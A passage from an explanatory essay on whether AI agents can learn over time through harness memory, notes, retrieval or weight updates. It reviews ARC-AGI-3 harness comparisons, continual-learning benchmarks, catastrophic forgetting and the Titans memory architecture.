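OpenAI doesn't report a separate score for each setting, so it is unclear which mattered more. The 25-point gain may also overstate the value of memory itself. OpenAI trains its models in conversations that keep the models' reasoning, so the official harness put Sol in an unfamiliar situation. A model that had learned to write its conclusions into its replies might have lost far fewer points.

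The result casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 replays from the two models, which had scored under 1%, and describes their failures mostly as failures to form a correct theory of the game. For example, GPT-5.5 noticed that one game involved mirror images but kept comparing it to Tetris, Frogger and Pong. A model that loses its reasoning after every move might well behave like this even if it reasons competently.

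Forgetting doesn't explain every failure, though. In one game, Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level with a false theory of what a click did, which better memory would only have preserved. It carried that theory into the second level and never recovered.

### Astra under two harnesses

OpenAI had tested its own model on the easier games. In September 2026, the foundation ran a similar comparison with GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward the notes a model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compact long conversations.

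| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
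| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The best scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels, but this hardly matters because all the Provider Adapter scores are so high. Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. On these games, being able to continue from earlier work evidently helped more than thinking harder before each move.

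On the public and semi-private games that Astra solved under both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs also used 49% fewer tokens and were about 3.7 times faster.

Oddly, under the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as much with no reasoning effort as with low effort, which ARC Prize doesn't explain. Perhaps Astra, with private reasoning switched off, did its thinking in its visible replies, which the harness carried forward, whereas at low effort it thought in private and lost the results. If so, the Provider Adapter must do more than preserve private reasoning, because Astra's score still rose by 61.5 points when it had no private reasoning to preserve (bottom row).

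Astra wrote its notes in a shorthand that ARC Prize found denser and more precise than the shorthand it had seen other models invent. In one game with mechanisms that lengthen and shorten, Astra recorded a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. In another, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to keep track of the time, its position and whether it was carrying anything.

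Notes like these are good at preserving the state of a game and the next few moves. They are probably worse at preserving why Astra rejected an earlier theory, which is the kind of detail Patel complained about losing when Claude Code summarised his sessions. This is a guess, because ARC Prize doesn't report which omissions led to which failures.

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. This result bears on the objection that a model can't learn anything really new from its context. The designers avoided letters, cultural symbols and similarities to existing games, yet Astra learned the rules from less interaction than people needed. However, the games are a favourable case because they have fixed rules, definite goals and immediate feedback. ARC Prize says that they don't represent the complexity of the real world and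 that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, because the 99.9% that many reports compared with Sol's score came from a different harness. Astra's gain over Sol was therefore 55 points with the poorer memory, more than the 36 points that Astra gained from the better harness at maximum effort. Some of the 55 points may reflect better note-taking, but a great deal of progress evidently came from changes to the model.

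The value of memory also seems to depend on the model using it. With the better harness, Sol reached only 38.3%, so something else was still limiting it, while Astra reached almost 100% on harder games. This would make sense if performance is limited by whichever is scarcer, memory or the skill to use it. Sol was short of both, while Astra under the Standard harness was mainly short of memory.

OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that it scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and that ARC Prize confirmed the result, but doesn't say which harness was used. The improvement over its predecessor would be a tenth of a point with the Provider Adapter, or 37 points with the Standard harness. The larger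 improvement would mean that a good enough model can manage with only its own notes.

### How much of a near-perfect score comes from memory?

Some harnesses have produced even larger jumps. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the team's open-source toolkit, compared with its official score of 30.16%. At first sight, the better harness seems to have added nearly 70 points.

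The two scores aren't comparable, though. The Strands team ran the test itself, and its post mentions no check by ARC Prize. The post also mentions 25 games, which is the size of the public set, and official scores never come from that set. The benchmark's designers warned that public scores are poor evidence of progress, and showed why by releasing a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. Nothing suggests that Strands replayed human moves, but its harness borrows heavily from research on the public games.

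Memory was part of the Strands design. The published code creates a new agent for each batch of moves, so nothing stays in the context window between batches. Instead, files hold the current board and a log of everything so far. But the agent could also search files, run shell commands and write Python, and it wrote 734 scripts over the 25 games. A script can go beyond remembering by locating objects on the board, simulating the rules or trying thousands of possible routes.

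Sol's results show how much such additions can matter. Retained reasoning and compaction raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. On the same games, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a score of 95.35% in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness has the model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program's predictions against the history, and use the program to search for a plan. They also reran every game that scored below 80, using a higher effort level, and kept the better score. The extra 57 points could come from the programs, the search, the second attempts or all three. A working program is a kind of memory, because it stores what the model has learned about the rules, but it also does reasoning the model would otherwise have to do unaided.

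Code may also help with perception, since these models receive the board as a grid of numbers or characters. The full title of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) states that perception, not planning, governs results on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC-AGI-3* takes the opposite view of perception, reporting that a harness from Duke raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game with the same input format. The format therefore isn't an absolute barrier, but a harness that lets a model examine the board with code may be solving a perception problem as well as a memory problem.

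*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang et al., 2026), also from Duke University, is the cleanest attempt to separate memory from tools. It tested the same coding agent with the same tools, with and without a complete log of the game. Without the log, the agent could still write its own notes and keep recent boards in its context. The log raised scores on the public games by an average of 18 points across GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5's score rose from 24.0% to 41.2%.

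The pattern across games supports the idea that memory caused the improvement. The agent did well with or without the log in games where the current board showed nearly everything that mattered. But in a maze game that required controlling two blocks at once, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it.

A log was of little use on its own, however. When GPT-5.5 could read the log but had no other tools, it scored 23.1%, slightly less than the agent with all the tools and no log. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, then adding Python raised it to 38.3%, and adding tools for writing and editing files raised it to 41.2%. So a perfect record helped much only when the model could also search and process it. The accountant's assistant would likewise need to search and process the emails it had saved.

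The size of the context window mattered much less. When Fox and colleagues started compaction at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, GPT-5.5 with the log scored 44.3%, about the same as before given the variation between runs. Without the log, its score fell as the window shrank. The agent could apparently work with a small context window as long as it had access to the full history.

### Breakdowns with room to spare

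Older tests of long-running agents are less encouraging about what memory can fix. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had agents operate a simulated vending machine. Each step was simple, but performance often deteriorated over long runs. The breakdowns had no clear relation to when the context window filled up, so running out of context doesn't seem to have caused them.

This is consistent with the ARC-AGI-3 results. The official harness began discarding Sol's reasoning after the first move, when the context window was nearly empty, so a model can lose track of its work long before it runs out of space. It can also overlook relevant information that is in its context, or draw a false conclusion early and keep acting on it. Better storage would directly fix only the loss of information.

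Later tests have made the vending task longer and more complicated. *AutoVend* (2026) describes a successor to *Vending-Bench* that runs for a simulated year, and cautions that an agent's final results reveal little about why it succeeded or failed. An agent might lose money because it forgot an order, misread a delivery date or chose bad prices. Giving the same agent a full record of its orders and dates would help separate these causes, much as the log did in the ARC-AGI-3 games.

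A perfect game score may not rule out such breakdowns either. TecStudio relays complaints from users of GPT-6.2 Astra that the model stops during long tasks to ask strange questions and gets stuck repeating the same steps. These are second-hand anecdotes from ordinary use, where harnesses and tasks vary widely. But ordinary work can last much longer than one of these games, with less definite goals and slower feedback.

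### From one game to the next

The ARC-AGI-3 comparisons show that retaining information within a single task can greatly help a model with fixed weights, but they don't test whether a model improves from one task to the next. In the PRO-LONG experiment, for example, each of the 25 games began in a fresh session with an empty workspace, so the agent carried nothing over from earlier games.

Fox and colleagues came closer to testing this with NetHack, an old computer game in which a player explores a dungeon and death is permanent. An agent played five games in a row and could keep its log from one to the next. The score estimates the chance that a human player who got that far would go on to win. With the log, GPT-5.6's best score in five games averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without it. For Kimi K3, an open model, the figures were 11.3% and 5.1%. The log helped only modestly in the first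 game, when there was nothing to carry over.

This is evidence that a persistent record can help a frozen model after a session ends. But all five games used the same random seed, the number from which the software generates the dungeon, so the log could have helped simply by recording where the dangers and stairs were. If each game used a different dungeon, those locations would be useless, and any remaining improvement would have to come from lessons that apply to NetHack in general.

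## Do agents with notes and retrieval improve with experience?

Unlike the NetHack agents, which replayed a single dungeon, an agent at work rarely gets exactly the same task twice. To be worth keeping, its notes have to help with tasks that are only similar to earlier ones.

### How a lesson gets from one task to the next

Researchers have been giving frozen models written memories since at least 2023. In *CLIN* (2023), an agent repeatedly attempted tasks such as boiling water in a simulator. After each attempt, a separate module updated a written memory, which included actions that hadn't helped. The agent improved across attempts even though the model's weights stayed the same.

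Coding agents can use the same cycle. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a bug in tablib, an open-source library for handling tables. The library accepts a list of column headers even if its length doesn't match the number of columns. Suppose an agent adds a check that rejects any mismatch. A test then fails because the check also rejects headers set before the table has any rows, which is when many programs set them. The agent should record that an empty table must accept headers of any length.

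The agent has to select that lesson from everything that happened. "Don't check headers" would also fit the failed test, but an agent that saved this instead would do worse later. The agent then has to write the lesson in a usable form. "Header check broke a test" is true but wouldn't help. In *IFCMemoryBench* (2026), a test about building projects, agents often retrieved notes on the right topic that lacked some of the needed facts, apparently because of how the agents had written them.

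Next, the harness has to index the note so that it can find it again. *SWE-Bench-CL* (2025) describes a typical design. After each coding task, the system summarises the problem, the solution, the reasoning, the tools used and whether the attempt succeeded, and converts the summary into a vector. When a new task arrives, the system converts its description into a vector too, and looks for the closest notes. A common measure of closeness between a task *q* and a note *m* is

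$$\text{sim}(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\|q\|\,\|m\|}$$

which is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction. The harness pastes the best few matches into the prompt, up to a token limit.

Suppose the next bug report is "importing an empty spreadsheet crashes". The header lesson is relevant because the spreadsheet has only a header row, but the two reports share few words, so a note about some other import crash could easily score higher. The problem gets worse as notes accumulate. If 40 notes match about equally well and the harness inserts 10, each has a one-in-four chance of getting in. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue that external memory doesn't escape the conflict between keeping old knowledge and absorbing new knowledge, because old and new experiences compete for retrieval when the context window is limited.

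Someone also has to revise the note when the facts change. If the library's maintainers later require every program to declare its columns first, the lesson becomes wrong, but its similarity score stays just as high. Even with the right, current note in its context window, the agent still has to apply it. If each of the six steps (selecting, writing, indexing, retrieving, revising and applying) independently works 90% of the time, a lesson gets through all of them only 0.9⁶ ≈ 53% of the time.

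### Different methods lose different things

| Method | What it keeps | How the material returns to the context window | What it tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| User profile | Short facts about a person, such as "wants invoices as PDFs" | The harness loads them when a conversation starts | Reasons and exceptions |
| Project file | Instructions and lessons for one project | The agent reads the file when it starts work | Accuracy, as the project changes |
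| Retrieval by similarity | Many separate notes or passages | The harness inserts the closest matches | Relevant notes in different words |
| Compaction | A summary of the session so far | The summary replaces the history | Details that seemed unimportant at the time |
| Context managed by the agent | Whatever the agent chooses | The agent decides what to shorten, drop or look up | Whatever the agent misjudges |

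*Benchmarking Continual Agent Memory for Online Learning, Transfer, and Forgetting* distinguishes memory of a person's preferences (personal memory) from memory that helps an agent get better at a task (system memory). It says most benchmarks test the two separately, even though a working assistant needs both.

Compaction by itself mainly keeps one session going. Its usual weakness is that the harness summarises when space runs out, which may be in the middle of a difficult step. Context-Folding lets the agent choose when to summarise. The agent opens a branch for a subtask, such as finding out why a test fails, and folds the branch into a short account of the outcome when it finishes. It learns to branch and fold well through reinforcement learning.

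Some of the benefit doesn't depend on training. In *Context Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model that managed its own context within a 32,000-token budget scored 73.7% on a set of terminal coding tasks, compared with 67.0% when it used summaries in the style of OpenAI's Codex. The two methods tied on another set. These gains are in finishing a long task, so they provide little evidence about whether an agent does the next task better.

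Agents can also search their own records instead of relying on similarity scores. *LongMemEval-V2* (2026) tests memory over web-task histories of more than 100 million tokens. An agent that searched files with coding tools answered more accurately than a system using an improved form of similarity retrieval. A coding agent can search for a word such as "header", read the results and try another word, whereas a similarity search usually runs only once.

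### What companies released in 2026

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it also changed how Codex handles a full context window. OpenAI explains that each round of compaction can lose details such as why a fix failed, and Patel made nearly the same complaint about Claude Code. With Astra, Codex can use notes and search earlier windows, so it doesn't have to keep compressing everything into a single summary. The tablib agent could look up why its header check failed even if it had made no note of the reason, but only if something prompted it to search.

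The feature was experimental and opt-in at launch, though OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra within weeks. The launch announcement gives no figures for how much it helps. OpenAI presents it as a way to get through long sessions, such as large code rewrites, and doesn't claim that Astra improves from one project to the next.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full* (October 2026) describes "Active Memory" as the ability to carry what matters to a user across conversations and bring back relevant details, but doesn't explain how it works.

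The published evidence comes from Meta's own tests. Muse Wonder Full scored 0.86 out of 1 on internal recall tests, according to Business Today's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Wonder*. Clubic's *Meta dévoile Muse & Wonder, ses premiers modèles d’IA « frontier »* reports Meta's claim that Muse Wonder also beat three competing models on MemoryBench, a test Meta's engineers designed. The test uses conversations of 64,000 to 100,000 tokens with many distractions and many details that contradict or update earlier ones, and another language model grades the answers. Meta did not adapt the prompts or tools for its competitors' models.

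The test rightly includes contradictory updates, which notes often fail to handle. But 100,000 tokens fit easily in one context window, so a model could score well without any lasting memory. A Meta researcher said in a launch video that the models could remember what matters to a user for months, but a test of this length can't establish that.

### Testing whether earlier tasks help with later ones

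To test learning, researchers need to check that an agent does later tasks better because of the earlier ones. Asawa and colleagues wrote six sequences of related tasks, 301 tasks in total, and had two or three experts check each sequence for realism. In one sequence, the agent answers 40 questions about a database of Amazon products. The database uses deliberately obscure names, such as "vrf" for the column showing whether a purchase was verified, and it lists electronics prices in cents but other prices in dollars. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question. If it answers correctly, its score is the fraction of those queries it didn't use, and if it answers wrongly, it scores zero. An agent that remembers what "vrf" means needs fewer queries on later questions.

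The control is the same system with its memory wiped before every task. If $\bar r_{\text{sf}}$ is the average score with memory, $\bar r_{\text{sl}}$ the average without it and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible score, the normalised gain is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{\text{sf}} - \bar r_{\text{sl}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{sl}}}$$

On the database questions, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.551 with memory and 0.205 without. The maximum score is 1, so it gained 0.346 out of a possible 0.795, or 44%. Measuring the gain this way avoids crediting a strong model for what it could already do without memory.

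The table compares three ways of giving Sonnet 4.6 a memory, with gains calculated from Asawa and colleagues' results for each task. "Full history" means everything so far stays in the context window. "Own notes" means Sonnet keeps a notepad, which the harness inserts at each step. Claude Code keeps one long conversation and compacts it as it grows.

| Task sequence | What an agent can learn | Full history | Own notes | Claude Code |
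|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 radio scans | Which channels exist, including silent ones | 24% | 23% | 35% |
| 19 software bugs | Where things are in two code projects | 23% | 8% | 6% |
| 20 sets of clinical data | What predicts survival in an invented disease | 7% | 16% | −13% |
| 40 database questions | Names, formats and quirks | 25% | 11% | 44% |
| 120 poker hands | The habits of three simple opponents | 3% | −25% | 7% |
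| 12 yearly sales forecasts | Growth rates across three shops | 71% | 75% | 65% |
| **Average** | | **25%** | **18%** | **24%** |

Full history's 25.4% was the highest average gain among the 12 systems Asawa and colleagues tested. They conclude that keeping the full history beats using systems built to manage memory. The results mostly support this. With GPT-5.4, however, Mem0, which extracts memories automatically and retrieves the ten most relevant, gained 20.2%, against 20.1% for full history, at the same cost. GPT-5.4 gained only 7.8% using its own notes. ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and was the most expensive system tested, at about $63 a run. The uncertainty ranges of the best few systems also overlap.

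Keeping the full history has an advantage here that it would lose in a real job, where six months of office work wouldn't fit in the context window and the agent would have to select what to keep. Asawa (2026) cautions in *Beyond Static Intelligence* that the sequences are only of medium length and may not have reached the limits of this method.

Nobody could get a perfect score on these tasks, so 25% also shouldn't be read as a quarter of what a person could learn. A perfect database score requires answering even the first question without looking at the database, and a perfect score on the bugs requires submitting each correct fix in a single step. According to Snorkel AI's public leaderboard, *Continual Learning Bench*, human baselines for some tasks are in progress. In late November 2026 the leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, with models no newer than Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4,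 so it had no scores yet for Astra or other recent models.

### Why agents with the right information still fail

In the sales task, an agent forecasts 75 figures and receives one overall score. After scoring 0.945, one agent decided that it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, and forecast about 230 every year. It then scored 0.936, decided that it had predicted too few, and forecast growth from 321 in 2036 to 580 in 2040. A drop of 0.009 in a score covering 75 predictions is hardly evidence about one bed frame, yet the agent drew a lesson from it and forgot the previous one.

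One failure in the clinical task had a different cause. The agent had stored relevant information but didn't recognise that it applied. Each study in this task measures only some of the variables that affect survival, so an agent has to combine each new study with earlier ones. By the fifteenth study, the agent's notepad contained information about 28 groups of patients that the new data didn't cover. The agent dismissed them as belonging to "a different study schema" and gave all 28 the same survival estimates. It scored 0.005, compared with an average maximum of about 0.16.

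Asawa and colleagues also compared performance just after a change in conditions with performance later. A gain on the first task after a change must come from older experience, while gains on the following tasks can come from quick adaptation. Sonnet, using its own notes, kept the most benefit from older experience but adapted slowly. GPT-5.4 kept almost none, even with the full history of earlier tasks in its context.

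### When old lessons do harm

Halfway through the database questions, a simulated migration adds a column of updated prices to the electronics table but leaves the old column in place. An agent that relies on its memory gets a plausible number from the old column instead of an error message, so its only warning is the feedback that its answer was wrong. Asawa and colleagues found that systems commonly kept incorrect early beliefs despite such feedback.

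An agent might also state the new price correctly when asked but still use the old one in its work. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) therefore scores what agents do in a simulated world, including whether they act on the latest value, as well as what they can recall.

Memory can substantially hurt performance, as in poker, where Sonnet won about 2.6 big blinds (the standard forced bet) per hand with no memory and 1.0 with its own notes. The opponents change during the sequence, from one who never folds to one who folds too readily, so a note like "never bluff" becomes bad advice. Outdated notes probably explain the drop, though Asawa and colleagues don't trace it to particular notes.

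*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) isolates this kind of interference in 12 rounds of code repair. The experiment held the learned skills fixed and changed only which tasks could retrieve them. This determined whether a skill that helped with one type of repair raised or lowered overall performance. Limiting each skill to its own family of tasks improved performance with Qwen models. This restriction works if someone can sort tasks into families correctly, but it also prevents a skill from helping with tasks outside its family.

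*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of task sequence in coding, research and language reasoning. In the planned sequences, an agent could reuse parts of earlier solutions, evidence or procedures. In the ordinary ones, reuse was not guaranteed. The study measured how much experience with earlier tasks improved performance on later ones. The planned sequences distinguished good memory designs from bad ones fairly clearly. In ordinary sequences and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes lowered performance. Most jobs probably fall somewhere between the two kinds of sequence, since work isn't arranged so that the solution to one task can be reused in a later one.

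*RealMem* (2026) tests memory systems on long projects, in which a user's goals change over many conversations and an assistant has to keep track of the current state. Every system it tested fell well short of the upper limit, set by an oracle that is given the right memories. The benchmark doesn't involve tools or check whether an assistant gets better at running projects, so the gap only measures how often systems fail to supply the right information. The conversations are also synthetic, so it's hard to know how large the gap would be with real clients.

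### Practice at a board game

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* is the closest test to Patel's idea of practice. It uses *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card-based game about exploring a wilderness. An agent plays the opening part of the campaign ten times. The first eight attempts are for learning, and its score is the better of the last two, out of 21 objectives. The context window fills up several times per attempt, so the agent can only retain what it learns through its notes or compacted summaries. In the control, the same model plays only twice, with no practice attempts. Both scores are the better of two attempts, so the longer run doesn't get extra chances to score well by luck.

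In July 2026, practice either made no measurable difference to agents' scores on the benchmark or lowered them. Generality Labs, which audited the benchmark for Epoch AI, found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 achieved five more objectives with practice than without it in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Epoch AI reports that more capable models take better notes.

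Some of the change may come from the test itself, because Epoch AI revised its prompts and other settings during those months. It made clearer to agents that they had to discover the 21 objectives. An agent could therefore score higher by writing down what counts as an objective, without playing any better. The gains from practice also seem to level off quickly. When Epoch AI tried 18 attempts instead of ten, it found little further improvement and dropped the longer runs to save money.

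### Do notes hold skill, or only facts?

These results fit two views. One is that external memory is already a partial form of continual learning, because a frozen model does better on later tasks when it has a record of its experience. The other is that external memory stores facts, and the skill that people gain from practice has to come from a source other than external memory.

Every system on Continual Learning Bench had a positive average gain, which is evidence that notes are of some use for learning. But the large gains are mostly in tasks where remembering facts explains them. The radio agent needs a list of channels, and the database agent needs to know what the columns mean. In the sales task, each year's files cover only one shop, and the older files disappear. An agent with memory has several years of data while the control has one, so much of its 70% gain could come from having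 more data.

Poker looks like a better test of skill, and the gains there were small or negative. But notes can hold the useful lesson about an opponent, which fits in a sentence such as "he calls every bet, so bet high with good cards". The agents either failed to infer the lesson or failed to apply it at the right time, and both are problems with the model using the notes. *SCLATE* (2026), which ran ten models across three agent harnesses, likewise found that models differ widely in how they use the same memory. If models are getting better at learning from notes, as the board game suggests, results from early 2026 will underestimate what notes can do.

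The best evidence that notes contain more than facts comes from tasks an agent hasn't seen before. In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), agents in a simulated physical environment gained experience on basic tasks and then attempted harder ones that combined the same abilities. The experience improved their performance substantially, although additional experience didn't always improve it further. Shu and colleagues found weaker results on held-out tasks, which is evidence against expecting similar gains everywhere.

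Part of the disagreement comes from treating procedures and judgement as the same kind of skill. An agent can write down a procedure, and a coding agent can store it as a program that runs exactly the same way next time. The sales agents, for example, could keep both their code and their fitted statistical models. Judgement is harder to store. Neither Patel's human editors nor the biologist looking for macrophages could have written a complete rule for what they had learned. Notes could still help by storing many labelled examples, if the model can generalise from examples in its context. None of these benchmarks tests that kind of judgement directly.

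Asawa suspects that learning will eventually have to involve changing a model's weights, and would prefer to train models to learn this way from the start instead of adding the ability to finished ones. He offers this as a research hypothesis, and his benchmark can't yet support it because all 12 systems tested so far keep their weights frozen. A fair comparison would give two copies of the same model the same experience, one as notes and the other as changes to its weights, and then test both on new tasks where the stored facts no longer apply.

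## Can a model store lasting memories in its own weights?

To fairly compare storing memories in notes with storing them in weights, researchers need a way to change the weights without damaging the rest of the model. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a finished model on even a few new facts often damages its earlier abilities. A memory with only two weights can show why this happens.

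### How one fact overwrites another

Suppose a small memory records whether each client wants invoices as PDFs (1) or on paper (−1). It has two weights, $w = (w_1, w_2)$. Each client has a two-number key, and the memory's output for a client is the dot product of the weights and that client's key. Hartley's key is $h = (1, 0)$. Grantley, a similar client, has the key $g = (0.6, 0.8)$. Both keys have length 1, and their overlap is $g \cdot h = 0.6$.

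The memory starts at $w = (1, 0)$, which gives the right answer for Hartley, 1. Grantley wants paper, but the memory answers 0.6, so the error is $e = 0.6 - (-1) = 1.6$. Gradient descent moves the weights in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, which here lies along Grantley's key:

$$w' = w - f e\, g$$

The step size determines *f*, the share of the error that the step removes. The new answers for the two clients are

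$$w' \cdot g = w \cdot g - f e, \qquad w' \cdot h = w \cdot h - f e\,(g \cdot h)$$

| Share of the error corrected | Answer for Grantley (should be −1) | Answer for Hartley (should be 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| 50% | −0.20 | 0.52 |
| 100% | −1.00 | 0.04 |

Correcting the whole error for Grantley erases almost everything the memory had stored about Hartley. A smaller step does less damage but also stores less about Grantley. The damage is $f e\,(g \cdot h)$, so it grows with the speed of learning and with the overlap between the keys, and it disappears if the keys are at right angles. For small steps, roughly the same relation holds in a large network, with gradients in place of keys, so two facts interfere when learning them changes the same weights.

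The memory has enough capacity for both clients, since the weights (1, −2) would give the right answer for each. But when a step is computed only from Grantley's error, nothing directs it toward those weights.

### Protecting old knowledge

One remedy is replay, training on old examples along with the new one. If the little memory fully corrects its answer for Grantley, then for Hartley, and repeats this three times, it answers −0.93 for Grantley and 1 for Hartley. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues object in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) that replay doesn't scale well, because a model with more experience has to rehearse more of it. Current models have also been through several rounds of training for different purposes, which makes it hard to choose examples that preserve the results of every round.

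Another remedy is to protect the weights that matter most to old knowledge. Hartley's answer depends only on the first weight, so the memory could freeze that one and lower the second to −2. Elastic weight consolidation, a method from 2017, is a softer version. It adds a penalty to the training loss,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \left(w_i - w_i^{\text{old}}\right)^2$$

where $F_i$ estimates how important weight *i* was to earlier tasks and λ sets the strength of the protection. But the longer a model learns this way, the more of its weights are important to something, which leaves less freedom for new material.

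A third option is to reduce the overlap by letting each new fact change only a few weights.

The brain seems to use several of these remedies at once. According to a theory from the 1990s called complementary learning systems, the hippocampus learns quickly and stores each experience in a pattern that overlaps little with others, while the cortex learns slowly. The hippocampus can learn in large steps because it doesn't have to hold a lifetime of knowledge. Replay then lets the cortex learn new memories interleaved with old ones. *Nested Learning* describes this replay as short bursts of hippocampal activity that repeat recent patterns in coordination with slower rhythms in the cortex.

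Rich Sutton thinks that forgetting is "totally curable". According to Sequoia Capital's summary of its interview with him and Khurram Javed, the cure lies in the ideas behind their continual backpropagation algorithm. Ordinary backpropagation works out how much each weight contributed to an error, so that training can adjust the weight. Continual backpropagation also keeps resetting a few units that contribute little to the network's output, so the network always has fresh units for new material.

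Resetting idle units could reduce forgetting if new facts were stored in the reset units without changing the others. However, the algorithm's main purpose is to prevent loss of plasticity, in which a network that has trained for a long time gets worse at learning anything new. It doesn't stop training from changing the busy units. A unit that matters only for a client who calls once a year might also look useless for most of the year and be reset. Sutton and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, which aims to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning. No one has yet tried these ideas at anything like that scale, so "totally curable" is still a prediction.

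### Titans, a memory that trains while it reads

Other researchers leave most of the model fixed and add a part that is meant to change. In *Titans*, Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025) combine attention with a small neural network, *M*, whose weights change as the model reads.

For each token $x_t$, the model computes a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, as in ordinary attention. A transformer would add this pair to its cache. Titans instead has *M* predict the value from the key, and measures the squared error:

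$$\ell(M_{t-1}; x_t) = \lVert M_{t-1}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

The gradient of this error with respect to the weights of *M* serves as a measure of surprise. If *M* already predicts the value well, the gradient is small and little changes. The write then takes two steps:

$$S_t = \mu_t S_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla \ell(M_{t-1}; x_t), \qquad M_t = (1 - \alpha_t) M_{t-1} + S_t$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the step size. The momentum term, $\mu_t S_{t-1}$, carries over part of the previous update, because the words after a surprising one may be worth remembering even if they aren't surprising themselves. The decay term, $\alpha_t$, shrinks the old weights to make room for new memories. To read from the memory, the model computes a query $q_t$ and runs it through *M* without changing the weights.

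The two-weight memory can stand in for *M*. It holds (1, 0), and the next pair is Grantley's key and the value −1. The prediction is 0.6 and the error 1.6, which makes the gradient 2 × 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.92, 2.56). Suppose the last update was (0.2, 0), and that μ = 0.5, η = 0.25 and α = 0.1. Then

$$S_t = (0.1, 0) - (0.48, 0.64) = (-0.38, -0.64)$$
$$M_t = (0.9, 0) + (-0.38, -0.64) = (0.52, -0.64)$$

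The memory now returns −0.2 for Grantley and 0.52 for Hartley, so a Titans write can still damage an old memory. It helps that the model learns during its original training how to form keys and set μ, η and α for each token. It could learn, for instance, to write strongly when a client states a preference and hardly at all during small talk. The real memory is also a network with many more weights, so it has more room for keys that don't overlap.

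Behrouz and colleagues trained versions with 170 million to 760 million weights, the largest about a hundredth the size of Llama 3 70B. At 760 million weights, the two best versions averaged 52.5% on a set of language and common-sense tests, compared with 48.6% for a transformer and 51.4% for the best competing model that also combined attention with a compressed memory.

The advantage was much larger on long texts. On the hardest of three needle-in-a-haystack tests, with 16,000 tokens, one version of Titans scored 95.2%. Three earlier designs that compress what they read all scored zero, though the comparison left out an ordinary transformer, which keeps every token. Removing decay from the memory module lowered accuracy on a long-context test from 92.7% to 85.6%. The researchers also prove that Titans can solve some problems outside TC⁰, the class of problems that transformers are limited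 to when they don't write out their reasoning.

All these tests measure memory within one sequence. The memory's weights change as the model reads a text, but no experiment saves them and loads them before another text. Titans is therefore evidence about working space, even though the information is in weights instead of a cache. An assistant could in principle save *M* on Monday evening and restore it on Tuesday morning, which would make *M* a persistent writable memory. It is unknown whether Hartley's preference would survive weeks of further writes, and the decay term gives some reason to doubt that it would.

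Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, came closer to testing this. No official code was available, so they built their own small version. When the model recommended films from a user's viewing history, the memory module raised its score for ranking the right film highly from 0.34 to 0.44, close to an established system's 0.45. But when they froze the rest of the model and let only the memory learn from new articles, 50 passes changed its accuracy only in the fourth decimal place, and further training slowly made it worse.

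They suspect that the frozen parts kept producing the same keys and values while the memory drifted away from them. That would be a serious problem for any design that adds a learning memory to a fixed model. The result is weak evidence about Titans itself, though, because the model was tiny and predicted only about 5% of hidden words correctly even in the main experiment.

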